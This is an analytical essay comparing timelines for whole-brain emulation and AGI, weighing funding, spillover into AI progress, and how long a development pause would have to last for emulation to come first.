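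Such large revisions are common. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. LEAP's panel includes superforecasters, so its 2050 median may well be too late. But the fact that forecasters underestimated the last 18 months of progress doesn't prove that the earliest forecasts are right.

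The table puts Schons's late 2040s date at about 22 years from now, and the pessimistic cases 20 and 50 years later than that. Each figure is the pace emulation research would need, as a multiple of the pace Schons already expects, for emulations to arrive at the same time as AGI.

| AGI arrives in | Emulation expected in 22 years | In 42 years | In 72 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22 | 42 | 72 |
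| 5 years | 4.4 | 8.4 | 14 |
| 10 years | 2.2 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| 23 years (LEAP's median) | Already ahead | 1.8 | 3.1 |

The memo estimates that AGI is most likely 5 to 10 years away and concludes that the two sets of forecasts barely overlap. A fly emulation might well arrive before AGI on those forecasts. But a fly's values would be unsuitable for a powerful AI, so a fly emulation would help the strategy only as a step towards emulating the human brain.

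Emulation has its best chance if AI progress stalls. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AI developers are using up gains they can make only once. They can't keep multiplying their spending after a single cluster of chips costs $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they can specialise their chips only so far. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, it could be a long way off. Koene proposes working on emulation now as insurance against that outcome. AI research has since accelerated, which makes a stall less likely but doesn't rule it out.

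### What supporters hope to gain

In May 2023, thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to discuss whether emulation could still arrive in time to make AI safer. Sandberg chaired the meeting with Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit. The institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) gives the central argument that an emulation would share human values because it copies a human brain. Emulations built before AGI might help people work out how to make AGI safe, or at least keep humans from being outmatched by it.

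In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom weighed whether to build emulations before AI. Emulations would have human motives, and people would understand their abilities better than those of an unfamiliar AI. But humanity would face two dangerous transitions instead of one, first to emulations and later to AI that surpassed them. Building emulations first is therefore useful mainly if they make the second transition safer.

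The workshop's organisers named three conditions for the strategy to work: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to greatly speed up emulation, and the effort must not create serious new risks or ethical problems. The first condition looked easier to meet in 2023 than it does now. Emulation has also progressed more slowly than some people hoped. One speaker, Robert McIntyre of Nectome, discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and thought a scan of every synapse could take one year and cost less than $100 million. More than three years later, nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain in that detail.

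Human values also depend on details that may be hard to copy. Small chemical differences seem to greatly affect the rules by which synapses change. The memo cites antidepressants, which alter how people process emotions, and lost sleep, which impairs memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might end up "effectively drunk or insane", or it might start out as a recognisable person and then drift, much as someone does after years of taking a drug.

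Schons expects the first emulation to combine data from many brains. If it does, nobody will be able to vouch for its character from knowing the person copied, as supporters might hope to do by choosing someone wise and trustworthy. Schons first studied emulation mainly because it might make AI safer, but is now less certain that it would, given how fast AI is developing.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises another objection, which applies especially to emulations built with AI's help. When researchers don't know how part of the brain works, they can train a neural network to stand in for it. Training rewards whatever makes the whole system perform well, and most ways of performing well differ from how a human brain does it. Each gap filled this way could therefore make the emulation more capable but less human.

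AI tools therefore help most with filling gaps in the measurements, which is also the work that most weakens the reason for wanting an emulation. If researchers wait for real measurements, the emulation will take longer but should be more faithful to a human brain. If they let AI fill the gaps, they might finish sooner, but with something that resembles de novo AI.

### How far money could go

Emulation research is so small that sums that are modest by AI standards could multiply its budget. The memo estimates that the field gets a few tens of millions of dollars a year at most, while AI research and development gets $100–200 billion. At the 2023 workshop, the three projects that participants liked best won grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

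Schons thinks that about $100 million could pay for a production line that records and maps many fly or fish brains. The first mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and the first human one tens of billions, or ten times as much if things go badly. On the optimistic figures, the whole path to a human emulation would cost less than the world spends on AI research in a year. A rich donor or a medium-sized country could raise s_E far more than the same money could raise s_A.

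The limits on parallel work would reduce how much the money could speed up progress, because researchers would duplicate some of one another's work. If ten times the effort brings five times the progress, as in the earlier illustration, the 20 years of work left in the example would take four years, and emulation would arrive a year before AGI. But suppose hiring, training and building laboratories took three years, and progress continued at the old pace until then. When AGI arrived after five years, emulation researchers would have done 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 years of the work, with seven years of work left.

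The memo predicts a delay of this kind, and therefore almost no benefit from extra money if AGI is less than five years away. New laboratories would need specialists whom other laboratories have spent years training. Money could also go to the wrong measurements, such as a mouse connectome without the molecular detail that an emulation turns out to need.

Foresight's workshop identified other obstacles that money alone might not remove. Universities tend to favour projects that produce results quickly, and many neuroscientists regard emulation as science fiction. Europe's Human Brain Project, which cost about a billion dollars, also damaged the field's reputation. Emulation would need a large organisation that works more like an engineering company than a group of academic laboratories.

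Supporters could also choose which AI tools to fund. A better general model, such as the next Claude, helps AI researchers at least as much as it helps neuroscientists, so funding one doesn't improve emulation's chances of arriving first. Better software for tracing neurons, controlling microscopes or detecting a failing tissue-slicing knife does, because it is of little use to anyone building a language model. A funder who wants emulation to come first should therefore prefer narrow tools, even if a general one would save neuroscientists more time.

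### Brain research that speeds up AI

A project meant to speed up emulation could also speed up AGI. The workshop's participants worried that understanding human cognition might help AI developers, but disagreed about how likely this was. In the arrival condition, such spillover reduces W_A, so a project could finish its own work sooner and still make emulation less likely to arrive before AGI.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes the most forceful version of the argument. Before researchers can emulate a whole brain, they will learn to reproduce parts of how it works, such as how a single neuron changes over hours or how a patch of cortex learns. AI developers could take any useful part, add training and computing power, and leave out whatever makes a brain distinctively human. The essay suggests that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would do harm,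 and that most projects that make real progress will end up in that range.

Secrecy might prevent this, but according to the essay, a project large enough to emulate a human brain would be unlikely to avoid leaks for many years. The essay treats connectomics as less of a concern, because a wiring diagram doesn't directly reveal how a brain learns.

At least one well-funded company is trying to do what the essay warns about. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports that Flourish has raised $500 million from Jeff Bezos and others to study real neurons and build AI that uses far less power. That is probably more than ten times what emulation research gets in a year. InternetUA's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* (2026) says the company is buying electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small repeating units of the cortex, and plans to apply the principles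 it finds to computer chips. Flourish is also designing a memory system, modelled on the hippocampus, that would let an AI keep learning while people use it.

The case of Flourish suggests that investors see something in the brain worth copying, and that they would readily use an emulation project's discoveries. But if Flourish finds the important algorithms first, an emulation project would add little to the danger, as the essay acknowledges.

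The history of AI gives some reason to think the spillover from neuroscience to AI is small. By the memo's count, neuroscience contributed strongly to only two of 20 major advances in neural networks, the basic idea of a neural network in 1958 and the image-recognition networks of 1989. Another five had weak links to neuroscience, and 13, including the Transformer, had none. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) also describes two fields that have grown apart.

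The memo uses this to estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive if emulation research received an extra $100 million. It assumes that neuroscience supplies 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's worldwide spending on the relevant kind of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, or a little under a day. The estimate ranges from about five hours under less worrying assumptions to four days under more worrying ones.

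The number of years until AGI doesn't affect the result. If AGI is further away, neuroscience has more AI progress to contribute to, but $100 million is a smaller share of all the neuroscience people will do before then, and the two effects cancel.

The one-day figure is an average over very different outcomes. A 1 in 2,000 chance of bringing AGI forward by five years also averages about a day. More importantly, the memo's 3% comes largely from a period when neuroscientists understood too little of the brain to offer AI developers much. The essay's claim is about a project that comes close to succeeding, which has no precedent in that period. Both could be right if a typical $100 million makes little difference but the rare successful project makes a big one.

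Koene's insurance policy has the same weakness. If today's AI methods stall, researchers get more time to build emulations, but Koene expects AI developers to then need new ideas, which Koene thinks may have to come from the human brain. Brain research might then contribute far more than 3% of AI progress.

### Emulation after AGI

If AGI comes first, it could finish the work on emulation fairly quickly. The memo estimates how long the remaining physical steps would take:

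- Working out how neurons compute and change would take 3 to 12 months, because cultured neurons are slow to mature.
- Scanning and emulating at least one mouse, then comparing its behaviour with the living animal's, would take two to four months.
- Preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain would take another two to four months.

These steps mostly have to follow one another, so the total is 7 to 20 months. According to the memo, about six months is possible if almost everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment, but more than a year is more realistic. Researchers might also want to emulate a monkey before risking a human brain.

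Even a year seems optimistic, because it leaves little time to build thousands of microscopes, and a few months of testing can't show whether an emulated person would stay sane for years. Amodei estimates that copying a particular person would take more than ten years even with powerful AI, roughly ten times as long as the memo estimates for the same goal. Nobody has evidence from comparable AI to show which estimate is closer.

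Work done before AGI may not shorten this period much. By the memo's guesses, everything the field achieves beforehand would save only half a month if AGI arrives in three years and two months if it arrives in ten, because a capable AI would soon redo most of the thinking. An extra $100 million today would bring emulation forward by about nine days and AGI by one day, by the memo's figures, but both are tiny next to a gap of a year or more.

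An emulation that arrived late would also struggle to compete with AGI. The memo estimates that running one at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. With enough chips it might run five times as fast as a person, but probably not ten, because all the chips have to exchange signals 10,000 times per simulated second. An hour of an emulation's thinking would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a highly paid person's, and AGI would presumably cost less than the person. At the workshop, Jacob Cannell argued that emulation makes economic sense only if it costs no more than AGI.

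Despite the high cost, people might pay for a few emulations to study human values or check an AI's plans. About 50 could run on 1% of the AI chips forecast in the memo for the end of 2027. But living people can do the same work for far less, and they would already be available when AGI arrived.

### What a pause would change

The ratio of the two speed-ups depends partly on what governments and companies allow. If they stopped developing more capable AI but let scientists keep the tools they already had, s_A would fall to zero while s_E stayed above 1. Neuroscience would catch up eventually, however small its speed-up. The pause would have to last

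W_E / s_E − W_A / s_A

years for the two to tie. In the example with 20 and 10 years of work left and AI research doubled, that is nearly 12 years if neuroscience goes 1.2 times as fast, and five years if it goes twice as fast. A slowdown could work as well. If new rules cut AI research to half its unaided pace, AGI would take 20 years, so neuroscientists would tie without any AI tools and win with even slightly useful ones.

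Published forecasts imply a longer wait. If AGI is five years away and human emulation is 22, AGI development would have to pause for 17 years for emulation to come first. The pause could easily need to be longer, because Schons's dates allow for AI tools that keep improving, and a pause would stop general models from getting better.

Such a pause would have to cover every developer able to reach AGI, in every country. Limits on chips or on the size of training runs wouldn't be enough, since developers can also build more capable AI on existing chips by improving their algorithms. The rules would have to permit some AI research, because neuroscientists need to train new programs to trace neurons and predict their activity. Inspectors would have to distinguish these programs from steps towards AGI. Partial emulations would be even harder to judge, because one that learned like a cortex might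 itself be the kind of AI the pause was meant to prevent.

The pause would also have to last. If it has a constant 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 78% chance of lasting five years but only a 43% chance of lasting 17. Governments could shorten the pause by starting it later, when AI tools were stronger. A pause just before AGI might need to last only a year or two, if those tools could do nearly all the intellectual work that emulation requires. But developers would then be very close to AGI, so a single defector could end the pause in weeks, and the tools themselves might already be dangerous.

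According to the memo, this kind of late pause is the only realistic way for emulation to reduce the risk from AGI. It gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in a way that nothing cheaper could match and, if they were, a 10% chance that international politics would permit a pause. That makes a 1% chance that both conditions for the strategy are met. Both 10% figures are guesses, and the second could change quickly if an accident frightened governments.

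Even then, extra money now would help only if the pause collapsed at just the wrong moment. Suppose emulation takes T months to build during the pause, extra funding shortens this by a small amount Δ, and the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. The chance that the funding makes the difference is about

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

The gain is largest when h = 1/T, meaning the pause lasts on average as long as the emulation takes to build. It is smaller if the pause is much more stable, because emulation arrives in time anyway, or much less stable, because the extra days aren't enough. With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3 months, $100 million could add at most 0.9 percentage points, and the memo uses 0.3 percentage points as a more typical figure.

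The memo then assumes that getting emulations in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying all the estimates together implies that $100 million would reduce that risk by about three in a million. If a useful emulation and a pause each had a 50% chance, the reduction would be 25 times as large, or about 1 in 13,000.

The calculation covers money spent speeding up emulation and is much less useful for judging the value of a pause. In the memo's example, a pause that lasts T months lets emulation arrive first with no extra funding. For supporters of the emulation-first strategy, extending a pause by a year would gain about 40 times as much time as spending $100 million, which gains nine days.
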